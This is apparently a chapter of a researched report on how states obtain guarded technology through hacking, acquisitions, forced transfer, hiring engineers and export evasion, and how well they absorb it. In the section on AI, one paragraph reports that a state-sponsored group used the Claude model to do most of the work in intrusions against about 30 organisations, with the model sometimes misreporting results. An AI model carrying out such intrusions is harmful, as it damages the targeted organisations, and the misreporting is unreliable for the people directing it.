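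No public evidence shows that anyone has stolen a complete F-35 design. The United States guarded parts of it even from its partners, and in 2009 said it would not give the software's source code to any of the countries helping to pay for the aircraft. The F-35 is therefore a clear success for hackers if success means getting controlled technical data out of a contractor's network, but not, on the public record, if it means getting everything needed to build the aircraft. The attackers may have got more than the public knows, but the best-documented losses came from the less protected networks and are little evidence of how well the isolated ones held.

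### The NSA's hacking tools

The National Security Agency is about as capable a defender as exists. It breaks into foreign networks for the United States and helps protect the US government's most sensitive ones. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that outside experts traced to the agency. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the tools may have been out of the NSA's control for about three years.

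In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited a month earlier, but many users hadn't installed the fix. North Korean hackers used EternalBlue that May in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. In June Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack that the White House estimated had caused $10 billion in damage. Hackers could use the stolen tool almost immediately because it was already a working program.

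The public still doesn't know who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. Many suspected Russia. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home about 50 terabytes of government material over two decades, but prosecutors never showed that he gave any of it to anyone. NSA hackers may instead have left the tools on a computer outside the agency during an operation. Using a tool also exposes it to its targets. The security firm Symantec found that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, before the leak. According to Symantec, the group had probably copied them from an attack it had observed.

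An employee stole the CIA's hacking tools in 2016, and the agency learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them. According to an internal CIA review, the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead.

Even a very well-resourced defender can't be sure of keeping files secret, particularly files it has to use. These cases can't show how often such losses happen, because both agencies hold many other secrets and nobody outside knows how many they have lost. Both losses became known because someone published the files, which a state that stole them would have little reason to do.

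### The 2015 agreement

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The agreement did not ban spying for military or political purposes, so Su's theft of fighter data for the Chinese army would arguably have fallen outside it.

The security firm FireEye studied 262 network compromises by suspected Chinese groups, mostly against American targets. It found that the number fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 a month by May 2016.

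But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which probably made it riskier for officers to hack for private profit. The threat of American sanctions in 2015 may also have contributed. FireEye attributed the decline to a combination of these causes.

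Chinese hackers may also have become harder to detect. For that alone to explain FireEye's figures, the share of intrusions detected would have had to fall to a sixth of its earlier level in three years, which seems unlikely. But the number of known intrusions would drop just as far if actual intrusions halved and the share detected fell to a third. The number of actual intrusions probably did fall, though FireEye's figures can't show by how much.

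Later evidence suggests that the more skilled thieves kept stealing. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men linked to the Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The campaign had begun around 2014 and continued through the supposed lull. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less reason to keep to the deal, and American officials had more reason to publicise violations. The agreement may have reduced careless hacking for commercial gain for a year or two, but there is little sign that it protected the technologies a state most wanted.

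### How AI has changed the balance

The intrusions at Google, RSA, Boeing and Microsoft took place before AI could do much of a hacker's work. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group got into a small number of its targets. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Kutscher describes malicious programs that query language models while they run, but says that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and organisational failures.

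Defenders use the same abilities. In August 2025 the Pentagon's DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Models have improved a great deal since then, and as of late 2026 they have made flaws much easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

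A defender benefits only after someone has written a repair and installed it. Kutscher estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its repair is released. An organisation that uses AI to search its own software and can repair it within hours may well become safer, but a small supplier that takes months to update its equipment will probably be less safe, as will the larger companies that connect to it.

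AI also lets the same number of hackers make more attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, going from 10 attempts to 100 raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 63%. Defenders would have to cut the chance per attempt to 0.1% to bring the risk back to about 10%. Better software alone may not achieve that, because intruders can still talk people into giving them access. Phone calls that did this were the second most common way in among the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

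## Purchase, partnership and hiring

Hackers and disloyal employees take guarded technology without its holder's agreement, but a state can also get it through a transaction. It can buy the company that owns the technology, require the technology as a condition of entering a market, hire engineers who know it, or buy equipment that contains it. These transactions always involve a willing seller, but the seller sometimes has no right to sell. An engineer may offer knowledge that belongs to an employer, and an exporter may offer a machine that its government has forbidden it to ship.

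Buying a foreign company is lawful unless a government blocks the sale. A country that makes foreign firms share technology in return for business usually acts within its own laws, though when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised not to make approval of foreign investment depend on sharing technology. Hiring someone is lawful almost everywhere, but using their former employer's secrets is not. Buying export-controlled equipment through a front company or with false paperwork is a crime in the exporting country. Paying for access to an AI model to copy its abilities is a newer kind of purchase, and it usually breaks the developer's terms of use.

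### Kuka and Aixtron

The German company Kuka is one of the world's leading makers of industrial robots. In 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea, which already owned 13.5% of it, offered €115 a share for the rest. The offer valued Kuka at about €4.5 billion, more than a third above its market price. Germany's economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, wanted a European company to make a rival bid, but none did. German law let the government stop a purchase only if it threatened public order or security, and his ministry found no such threat.

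Midea promised to keep Kuka's German plants and jobs until 2023 and to leave Kuka in control of its patents and customer data. By August 2016 Midea had secured almost 95% of Kuka's shares, and the deal closed in January 2017, after American regulators also approved it.

Aixtron, a company near Aachen, makes machines that deposit very thin layers of material to form LEDs and other chips, some of which have military uses. A Chinese investment fund, Fujian Grand Chip, offered about €670 million for the company in May 2016. Aixtron's share price had collapsed a few months earlier, when a Chinese customer, San'an Optoelectronics, cut a large order. Reporters later found links between San'an and the fund. San'an may have cut the order to make Aixtron cheaper, though nobody has proved it.

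The German ministry approved the sale in September and withdrew its approval in October, reportedly after American officials warned it about military uses. Aixtron had a subsidiary in California, so the United States could also review the sale. In December President Obama forbade the fund to buy the American part of the business, and the fund dropped its bid.

Midea got more by buying Kuka than a thief could have taken, because the engineers and their tacit knowledge came with the company. But Germany had given Kuka no special protection, so the sale isn't evidence of how well such protection works.

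Aixtron is better evidence, because two governments intervened and the buyer got nothing. China still obtained such machines, because the Shanghai company AMEC had been developing its own since before the bid. By 2018, AMEC had taken most of the Chinese market for the kind used to make blue LEDs. Its founder had spent years at American chip-equipment companies.

### How governments screen foreign investment

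The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, examined both deals. Companies usually notify it voluntarily, but they must notify it of some deals that involve critical technology or a foreign government's stake. They can send a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which it reviews for 45 days and can investigate for another 45.

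If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate conditions, such as keeping certain trade secrets from the new owner. If no conditions would be enough, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. Most companies abandon the deal before then. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists 140 declarations and 207 notices, and gives these outcomes for the notices.

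| Notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All notices | 207 |
| Went on to a full investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn, deal abandoned over security concerns or terms | 7 |
| Withdrawn, deal abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Blocked by the president | 2 |

From 2016 to 2025, presidents made decisions on only nine of 2,263 notices. Aixtron was the only one in 2016.

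Wolters Kluwer's *Increased FDI scrutiny* explains that each European Union member state decides for itself whether to allow a foreign investment, while the Commission and other member states exchange information about it. Germany's economics ministry received a record 339 notifications in 2025, about 30% more than the year before, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Eighty came under its special rules for sensitive sectors such as defence.

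The ministry has become stricter since the Kuka sale. Dechert reports that the ministry blocked a Chinese purchase of MAN's gas turbine business in July 2024, although several experts thought military use was extremely unlikely and the business might not survive without the investment.

Authorities across the EU handled 4,773 foreign investment cases in 2025. According to Gide's *Foreign Investment Control in France and in the European Union*, they cleared 87% of the cases they formally screened without conditions, cleared 9% with conditions and prohibited about 1%, and companies withdrew the other 3%.

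Most foreign buyers aren't trying to get guarded technology, so these figures don't measure how often attempts to buy it succeed. Only nine of the 207 American notices ended with a deal blocked or abandoned over security, which would imply a success rate above 90% if every buyer were after guarded technology. But the American filings for 2025 included a vegetable farm and a child care business, and many of the buyers came from allied countries. Only eight of the filings involving critical technology had a Chinese buyer.

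The American figures also count filings rather than deals. Chinese investors filed more notices than investors from any other country, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most distinct deals. Some buyers never propose a deal they expect to be blocked, and others don't notify CFIUS. In 2025, CFIUS opened official inquiries into 62 unfiled deals.

The outcomes are also poor evidence of whether technology moved. A buyer may win approval by accepting conditions that keep it away from the most sensitive work, or may be refused and get the technology another way. Some refusals are later reversed. President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed the deal after a second review.

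### High-speed trains in China

In 2004 China's railway ministry invited bids for trains that could run at 200 kilometres an hour. Foreign manufacturers had to work with a Chinese partner and transfer technology to it. The ministry bought trains for the whole country, so a company that refused its terms lost the entire market. Siemens held out for a higher price and won no order, then made a cheaper offer the next year and won one.

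Kawasaki of Japan accepted the terms in the first round, although Central Japan Railway, which runs the bullet trains between Tokyo and Osaka, had opposed selling the technology to China. Under the contract for 60 trains, Kawasaki delivered three complete and six as kits for its Chinese partner, Sifang, to assemble. Sifang built the other 51 itself, with a growing share of Chinese parts, and Kawasaki trained Sifang's engineers.

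In 2010 Sifang introduced a faster train, and Chinese companies soon began applying for foreign patents. Kawasaki objected that the new train relied on Kawasaki technology, which the contract allowed Sifang to use only in China. The ministry replied that Chinese engineers had redesigned the train. Kawasaki threatened to sue but never did, so no court has decided who was right.

Kawasaki later regretted the deal, but it had agreed to let Sifang build trains for China, so that part wasn't theft. The transfer was also a success for the buyer. By the end of 2024, China had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed line, more than the rest of the world combined.

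Competition among the sellers made the technology hard to protect. If each of four manufacturers had independently had a 70% chance of refusing the ministry's terms, the chance of all four refusing would have been 24%. The real chance was probably lower, because each knew that if it refused, a competitor would get the order.

### Engineers from leading chip firms

Liang Mong-song was a senior research director at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He left in 2009, taught at a South Korean university, and joined Samsung in 2011, after his non-compete agreement had expired. TSMC sued him, saying he was giving its secrets to Samsung. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year, but Samsung was already mass-producing a generation of chips that TSMC was not yet making in volume. In 2017 Liang became joint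 chief executive of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, which is partly state-owned. Two years later SMIC was making chips of that generation.

Some governments recruit on a large scale. Kao and Tadepalli note that the American chemical industry caught up with Germany's in the 19th century by hiring German chemists, who brought trade secrets with them, and that the United States recruited hundreds of German scientists after 1945. More than 7,000 people had joined China's Thousand Talents Plan by 2018. After American investigators began to scrutinise the plan, China took its membership list offline and launched a similar programme under a new name, according to ITIF.

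The FBI warns that legitimate sharing is "not the norm" in such programmes, but this is hard to reconcile with the number of prosecutions. The Justice Department had brought just over 70 cases under the China Initiative by 2021. Even if each had involved a different Thousand Talents recruit, that would be about 1% of the participants. Many thefts may have gone undetected, but the known cases don't support treating participation as evidence of theft.

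### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

Chipmakers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength, to mass-produce the most advanced chips economically. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* reports that the machines cost about $250 million each and took nearly two decades to develop, and that ASML says it has never sold one to China.

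In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chip machine. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, the prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, and the team that completed it in early 2025 included former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

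Huawei had been recruiting ASML engineers since at least 2020, and some former ASML employees worked on China's prototype EUV lithography machine under false names, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The recruits reportedly included Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. The team also used parts from ASML's machines, but one of Reuters' sources said it couldn't have built the prototype without the engineers' expertise.

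China aims to make chips with its own EUV machines from 2028, though some experts think 2030 is more likely, according to Engadget's *China reportedly has a prototype EUV machine built by ex-ASML employees*. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide and suggests the late 2030s for commercial-scale production. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, so hiring its engineers provides only part of the necessary knowledge.

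In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. The company says that 90% of the parts are Chinese, but the source is still three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production machines have used 250 watts or more. If throughput depended only on the power of the light source, a machine that processed 170 wafers an hour at 250 watts would process about ten at 15 watts. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. They suspect that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless.

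These forecasts could prove too pessimistic about China. Low and colleagues also suggested the mid-2030s for commercial-scale production of immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. Six weeks later, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that, according to a source, China had begun mass-producing them, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned for 2026. Nobody outside China has yet shown how well they work. By late 2026 China had obtained a good deal of ASML's knowledge and used it to build a prototype EUV machine, but not one that a chip factory could use.

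### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines that could cut metal along nine axes at once. Machines like these can shape a large propeller precisely, which makes a submarine quieter. Kongsberg, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled the machines.

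Western governments had agreed through a committee called CoCom not to export such equipment to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, and Kongsberg also misdescribed its computers. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale told CoCom about it in 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the story, and Japanese officials believed the company until the Americans presented more evidence. After the sale became public in 1987, Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress later banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years.

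American officials blamed the machines for making Soviet submarines much harder to track. But the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, and John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviets, had already told Moscow how easily the US Navy could follow them. Norwegian police later concluded that other Western companies had sold the Soviets similar machines. The purchase clearly succeeded, but how much the machines improved the submarines is uncertain.

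Toshiba Machine knew who its customer was and deceived its own government, but a buyer who uses a front company also deceives the manufacturer. In the early 1980s Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, used a South African company to buy powerful American VAX computers intended for the Soviet Union. Customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized containers of the equipment in November 1983.

### When hiring becomes theft

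A company that hires an experienced engineer is paying for what that person learned elsewhere, and some of that knowledge will be secret. Employers argue that a secret remains theirs even if someone has memorised it, and American courts have often agreed. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at a rival drinks company for about five months, because he would inevitably have relied on PepsiCo's plans.

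Engineers reply that they can't leave their experience behind. Someone who knows that a method fails would have to waste months retrying it at the new company to avoid using the old one's knowledge. California courts reject the reasoning in the PepsiCo case, and the state refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. Many economists think this helped Silicon Valley grow, because ideas spread as people changed jobs.

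A government may object even if the employer doesn't, because it cares which country gains the knowledge. In 2022 the United States required its citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, whether or not the work used anyone's secrets. The same year, Taiwan made passing key national technologies to a foreign power a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. But China can fairly say that many of the people it recruits are its own citizens coming home.

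Hiring arguably becomes theft when the new employer seeks a particular secret, and not just the skill of the person who knows it. A request for documents is the clearest sign. According to ITIF, Yu Long, who worked on military aircraft engines for an American company, applied to the Thousand Talents Plan. The Chinese side, it says, asked him for documents from his job to support his application. American agents arrested him in 2014 after he tried to fly to China with files on the F-22 and F-35 engines.

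By that standard, Liang's move to SMIC looks like hiring, because no court found that SMIC had sought a particular TSMC secret. The ASML engineers are harder to judge. The false names were meant to hide who was working on the project, but a lawful secret project would also hide this. Still, a team that recruits ASML's engineers to copy ASML's machine will almost certainly ask them for details that ASML regards as secret. ASML's contracts forbid them to answer, but such clauses are difficult to enforce in China, according to heise online.

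### Whether closing one route opens another

A state that can't buy a technology has more reason to steal it or to hire the people who know it. EUV fits this pattern. The Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping an EUV machine to a Chinese customer in 2019, and Huawei was recruiting ASML's engineers by 2020. But the United States also sanctioned Huawei in 2019, and China had already been funding EUV research for years, so the recruitment might have happened anyway.

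The broader figures are no clearer. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, Chinese investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018, as both countries tightened their rules. American prosecutors then brought more cases of suspected Chinese theft, but they had also just launched the China Initiative, so they may only have been looking harder. Nobody has counted attempts by every route before and after one of them closed, which would be necessary to tell whether theft itself increased.

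Some diversion is still likely, but it probably cancels only part of the benefit of closing a route. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of getting a technology by purchase and, independently, a 20% chance by hiring, so its overall chance is 60% if it tries both. If a government blocks the purchase and the state spends the money on hiring instead, raising that chance to 35%, the state is still less likely to get the technology than before. A state that buys first presumably does so because buying is cheaper or works better, so its second choice will usually be worse.

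Selling a state what it wants does not necessarily stop it from stealing or copying. The Straits Times reports that ASML still made about 16% of its sales in China in the first half of 2026, mostly from older machines, while Chinese companies worked to replace them. Those older machines also supplied parts for the EUV prototype, so lawful purchases can make copying easier.

Companies seldom close the routes they control. Kao and Tadepalli found that firms hit by espionage were no less likely afterwards to patent inventions with partners in China or other foreign countries. Closing a route can also make the next attempt harder to detect. Fujian Grand Chip had to announce its bid for Aixtron, which gave two governments months to examine it. The ASML engineers, by contrast, had been working in Shenzhen for years before the public heard about the prototype.

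## Whether the thief can use what was stolen

The team behind China's EUV prototype had former ASML engineers and ASML parts, but that was not enough to make a working chip. Absorption, the step from obtaining a technology to making it work, also takes laboratories, machine tools, suppliers and much tacit knowledge. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) borrows an example from the management scholar Marco Iansiti. An employee with thirty years in manufacturing will probably see that one design detail is easier to make than another, but may not be able to explain why, in which case a spy won't find the reason in the employee's files.

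### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli, two security researchers, argue that a rising power can no longer match the best weapons by stealing their designs. A century ago, copying worked well. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made, and by 1913 Japan had commissioned battleships bigger and faster than Britain's. In the 1930s Germany went from almost no aircraft industry to the forefront of aviation in three years. The main obstacle then was paying for factories, because the science was fairly elementary and a car maker could also build aircraft engines with its tools and workers.

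A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of parts, and one of the 2010s had about 300,000. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. The difficulty grows faster than the number of parts, because the parts also have to work together. If there are n parts, the number of pairs is

n(n−1)/2

so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 parts make about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find out which ones do. Much of what they learn from years of testing stays in their heads.

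Small errors also matter more. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft easier for radar to detect. Copying a drawing that calls for flush screws is easy, but getting every screw flush takes skilled workers and careful inspection. American shipbuilding workers take six to eight years to reach 90% of their peak productivity.

Sometimes a thief lacks the machines needed to use what was stolen. John Walker's spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to cut them. Gilli and Gilli use this case to show that stolen information is no substitute for an industrial base. But a thief can sometimes buy what is missing, as Moscow did when it later bought more accurate machines from Toshiba Machine.

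Japan's F-2 fighter is better evidence for their argument. Japan led the world in many areas of high technology, had worked with American weapons makers for decades, and based the F-2 on the F-16C with American consent. The F-2 was still no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce. Some of the extra cost probably came from building so few, but a country working only from stolen files would have had a harder time than Japan.

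### Judgement in nuclear weapons design

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said that computer simulations could not fully settle whether a new design would work. Designers also relied on judgement learned from experienced colleagues and from comparing their own predictions with the results of nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, this judgement would die out, and a later state would have to reinvent part of the craft even if it had the documents.

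They also pointed out that copying the atomic bomb took longer than inventing it. The Manhattan Project took about three years, from 1942 to 1945. The Soviet Union needed four years of all-out effort after Hiroshima, although it had a detailed plan of the American bomb. Britain took five, from 1947 to 1952, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

These comparisons are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because the Soviets spent much of that time getting uranium and making plutonium. The first Soviet and British bombs worked when tested, so a state could evidently make a heavy, simple bomb without judgement passed down over decades. That judgement probably matters more for a compact modern warhead, which leaves less room for error.

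### Chinese fighters, engines and submarines

Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's effort to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter. They judged that China was still struggling in 2018, despite having money, access to world markets and a huge hacking programme. The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) put China behind in stealth, aerospace software and turbofan engines. According to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023), China's J-20 stealth fighter still had interim engines in March 2023, twelve years after its first flight, while the intended engine, the WS-15, was in flight tests.

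Fighter engines are hard to make partly because of their turbine blades. The gas that drives the blades can be hotter than the melting point of their metal, so the best blades have internal cooling channels and a heat-resistant coating. Foundries also cast the body of these blades as a single crystal, because hot metal under load tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals.

A thief who steals a turbine blade can measure its shape and analyse the alloy, but can't learn from it how quickly the foundry drew the mould out of the furnace or which faint flaws its inspectors learned to reject. The foundry learned these things by scrapping many blades, and a thief may have to do the same. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Already, but Not Yet*, Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College called the metallurgy of fighter engines a "bottleneck" for China. There is no public account of which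 blade secrets, if any, Chinese spies obtained, so the bottleneck is evidence that the engines are hard to make, not that a particular theft failed.

Submarines are a counter-example. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* reports that China made its nuclear submarines quieter in roughly half the time the United States and the Soviet Union needed. Latecomers often move faster because they know what is possible, but CSIS suspects that espionage helped because China was generally slower than others at developing advanced technology.

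China has also become much more technologically capable since Gilli and Gilli wrote. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes it as competitive or dominant in the high-tech sectors that matter most, and criticises Western observers for still thinking of it as a copycat. This is mainly evidence of Chinese innovation, but a country that can do its own advanced research can also make better use of what it steals. The engineering files that Chinese hackers took in 2009 would probably be more useful to China if it stole them today.

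### What East Germany gained

The best evidence that a state can benefit from stolen technology comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies, and its database of the technical information they sent survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the database to estimate how much the East German economy gained. An earlier working paper with the same title (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) explains the method in detail.

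The database lists 189,725 items received from 1968 to 1989 and gives the date, source and keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "IBM", for each. The economists matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors and used these matches to place 151,627 items in at least one sector. About two-thirds of those items concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

For each sector, they then calculated total factor productivity, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. The gap they studied was the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. In simplified form, their model was

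change in gap over the next 3 years = ρ × (items received in the past 3 years ÷ output) + other factors

The other factors were the difference in patenting, the existing gap, and effects specific to each sector and period. The 2017 estimate of ρ was −0.049, with output measured in millions of euros. A one-standard-deviation increase, 1.4 items per million euros, therefore narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points over three years (1.4 × 0.049 ≈ 0.07).

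This could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies into sectors that were about to catch up anyway. To check, the economists predicted the flow of information from where informants worked in 1970, before later changes in the Stasi's priorities. They also used the information lost when productive informants dropped out, often for reasons probably unrelated to the Stasi's plans. Both methods gave larger effects than the basic estimate. The flow of secrets to East Berlin also didn't predict how West Germany's productivity changed relative to 18 other countries, apart from one borderline result for Luxembourg, which is unsurprising with that many comparisons.

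By the 2020 estimate, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

That was a large benefit for East Germany but a small part of what it needed to catch up. The 2017 figures imply that East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level in 1989. Without espionage, the later estimate would put that ratio 13.3% lower, at about 30%. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the 2017 version implied a drop of only about 6%, less than half the later estimate.

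Most of the 151,627 items were probably of little use. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it assessed as "very valuable", and these seem to have produced most of the gain. Espionage helped most where East German industry was already close to West Germany's level. The economists found no clear effect in the quarter of observations with the widest gap. This supports Gilli and Gilli's view that a thief needs considerable ability of its own.

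Theft can help a country even as it falls further behind, as happened in East German electronics. West German productivity in that sector was 376% higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. The 2017 working paper estimates that without espionage the gap would have reached 562%. Gilli and Gilli ask whether theft lets a country catch up with the leader, and East Germany did not catch up. Glitz and Meyersson ask whether the country does better than it would have done without stealing, and by this estimate East Germany did.

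Espionage also reduced East Germany's own research, at least as measured by patent applications. By the 2017 estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information was associated with 0.16 fewer applications per million euros of output over the next three years, about half the average. Espionage still raised productivity overall. In the simulation without it, extra patenting made up for only about a quarter of the lost productivity. But a country that relies on stolen designs gets less practice in producing its own, and Meyersson said espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader", according to OODA Loop.

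The historian Kristie Macrakis had earlier argued that the Stasi's technical espionage failed because the secrecy it required was bad for science. She nevertheless welcomed the study for quantifying her own work, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off—Until it Backfired* (2017). The result may not apply to other countries, because East Germany had a planned economy and faced an extensive trade embargo. The economists acknowledge both limits, according to Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. A state that can buy technology or learn from foreign partners has less to gain from stealing it.

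### What American companies lost

Kao and Tadepalli studied the effect on victims by comparing companies that had lost information with others in the same industry and year, from four years before the theft to ten years after it. Five years after a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than the comparison implied. A company whose revenue stayed flat while its competitors' grew by two-thirds would also count as 40% lower, so not every victim necessarily shrank.

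A second comparison group, companies that thieves had targeted without success, showed no such decline. If thieves had simply chosen companies that were about to struggle, these companies should have struggled too. The difference between successful and failed thefts is clear for revenue (p = 0.003) but not for research spending (p = 0.27), so the evidence that theft cuts research is weaker. The dataset has only 38 failed attempts, and not all of them were against companies with public accounts. Companies that stopped a thief may also have been better run in other ways, which would have protected their revenue.

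Losses were concentrated in cases where the victim claimed high damages and in industries that spent relatively little on research. The researchers argue that this is because such industries depend on a few long-lasting technologies. In a fast-moving industry, the stolen technology would soon have become obsolete anyway.

American exports in the targeted sectors were 60% lower ten years after the first theft. Chinese exports in those sectors fell at first and then recovered, with no net rise, while world exports fell by 10%. The researchers suggest that Chinese firms couldn't take full advantage of what they had obtained, which would fit the argument about absorption.

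That conclusion is doubtful, because Chinese exports rose after failed attempts. Taken literally, the two results would mean that successfully stealing American technology hurt Chinese exports. The sectors probably differed in ways the comparison missed. Exports are also an incomplete measure of China's gain. If a Chinese factory used a stolen process to make goods that China had been buying from the United States, American exports would fall and Chinese exports wouldn't change. Improvements to weapons for China's own forces wouldn't appear in the figures either. The analysis also covers only discovered thefts.

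A victim can lose far more than the thief gains, even when the copy works perfectly. Suppose a company sells a million devices a year for $100 each, and each costs $60 to make, so the company's profit is $40 million. A rival steals the design, and competition drives the price down to $65, with each company selling half a million. Each now earns $2.5 million, so the thief has gained $2.5 million and the victim has lost $37.5 million. Customers save the other $35 million. If the copy is poor, the thief may gain nothing, but the victim may still have to cut its prices or pay to replace the technology.

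### Two East German computer projects

East Germany copied one American computer quite successfully and later failed to make a competitive memory chip, although it used espionage for both. By 1970 its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, the leading business computer of the 1960s. By 1973 the state firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. The engineers had a complete machine to study and could adapt the design to components that Eastern bloc factories could make. Compatible machines could also run IBM's software without anyone having to rebuild it. The Tu-4 bomber succeeded for similar reasons.

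In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants supplied production information and a sample in the summer of 1988. An informant code-named Joker obtained more of the technology on 3 September. The firm presented its own chip to the East German leader, Erich Honecker, nine days later, so Joker's delivery is very unlikely to have helped with that chip.

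The chip was a technical achievement but a commercial failure. Marotz (2014) writes in *On the way to world class* that the research centre in Dresden made only small quantities, and that each chip would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. Toshiba had been mass-producing such chips for two years and was already developing a 4-megabit version.

A sample shows what a finished chip looks like, but making one takes hundreds of steps with very few mistakes. Suppose a process has 300 steps, and a mistake in any one of them ruins the chip. If each step goes right 99% of the time, only 0.99^300, or about 5%, of the chips will work. At 99.9% per step, about 74% will work. Factories learn how to make that improvement largely by running production, and they also need precise equipment and very pure materials, which Western export controls made hard for East Germany to buy.

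The two projects differed in how complete the stolen material was, how close the engineers already were to making the product themselves, and whether they could get the machines and parts they needed. Strength in one of these areas can sometimes make up for weakness in another, as when Abdul Qadeer Khan brought Pakistan his own experience and knowledge of European suppliers along with the centrifuge designs.

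| What the thief has | What remains to be done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A working program | Run it on a suitable computer | The NSA's EternalBlue |
| A complete machine, with usable substitutes for its parts | Measure it and adapt the design | The B-29 and the IBM 360 |
| Designs, knowledge of suppliers and an experienced insider | Build a plant and learn to run it | Urenco's centrifuges |
| A sample and part of the production process | Work out the rest and get the equipment | The 1-megabit chip |
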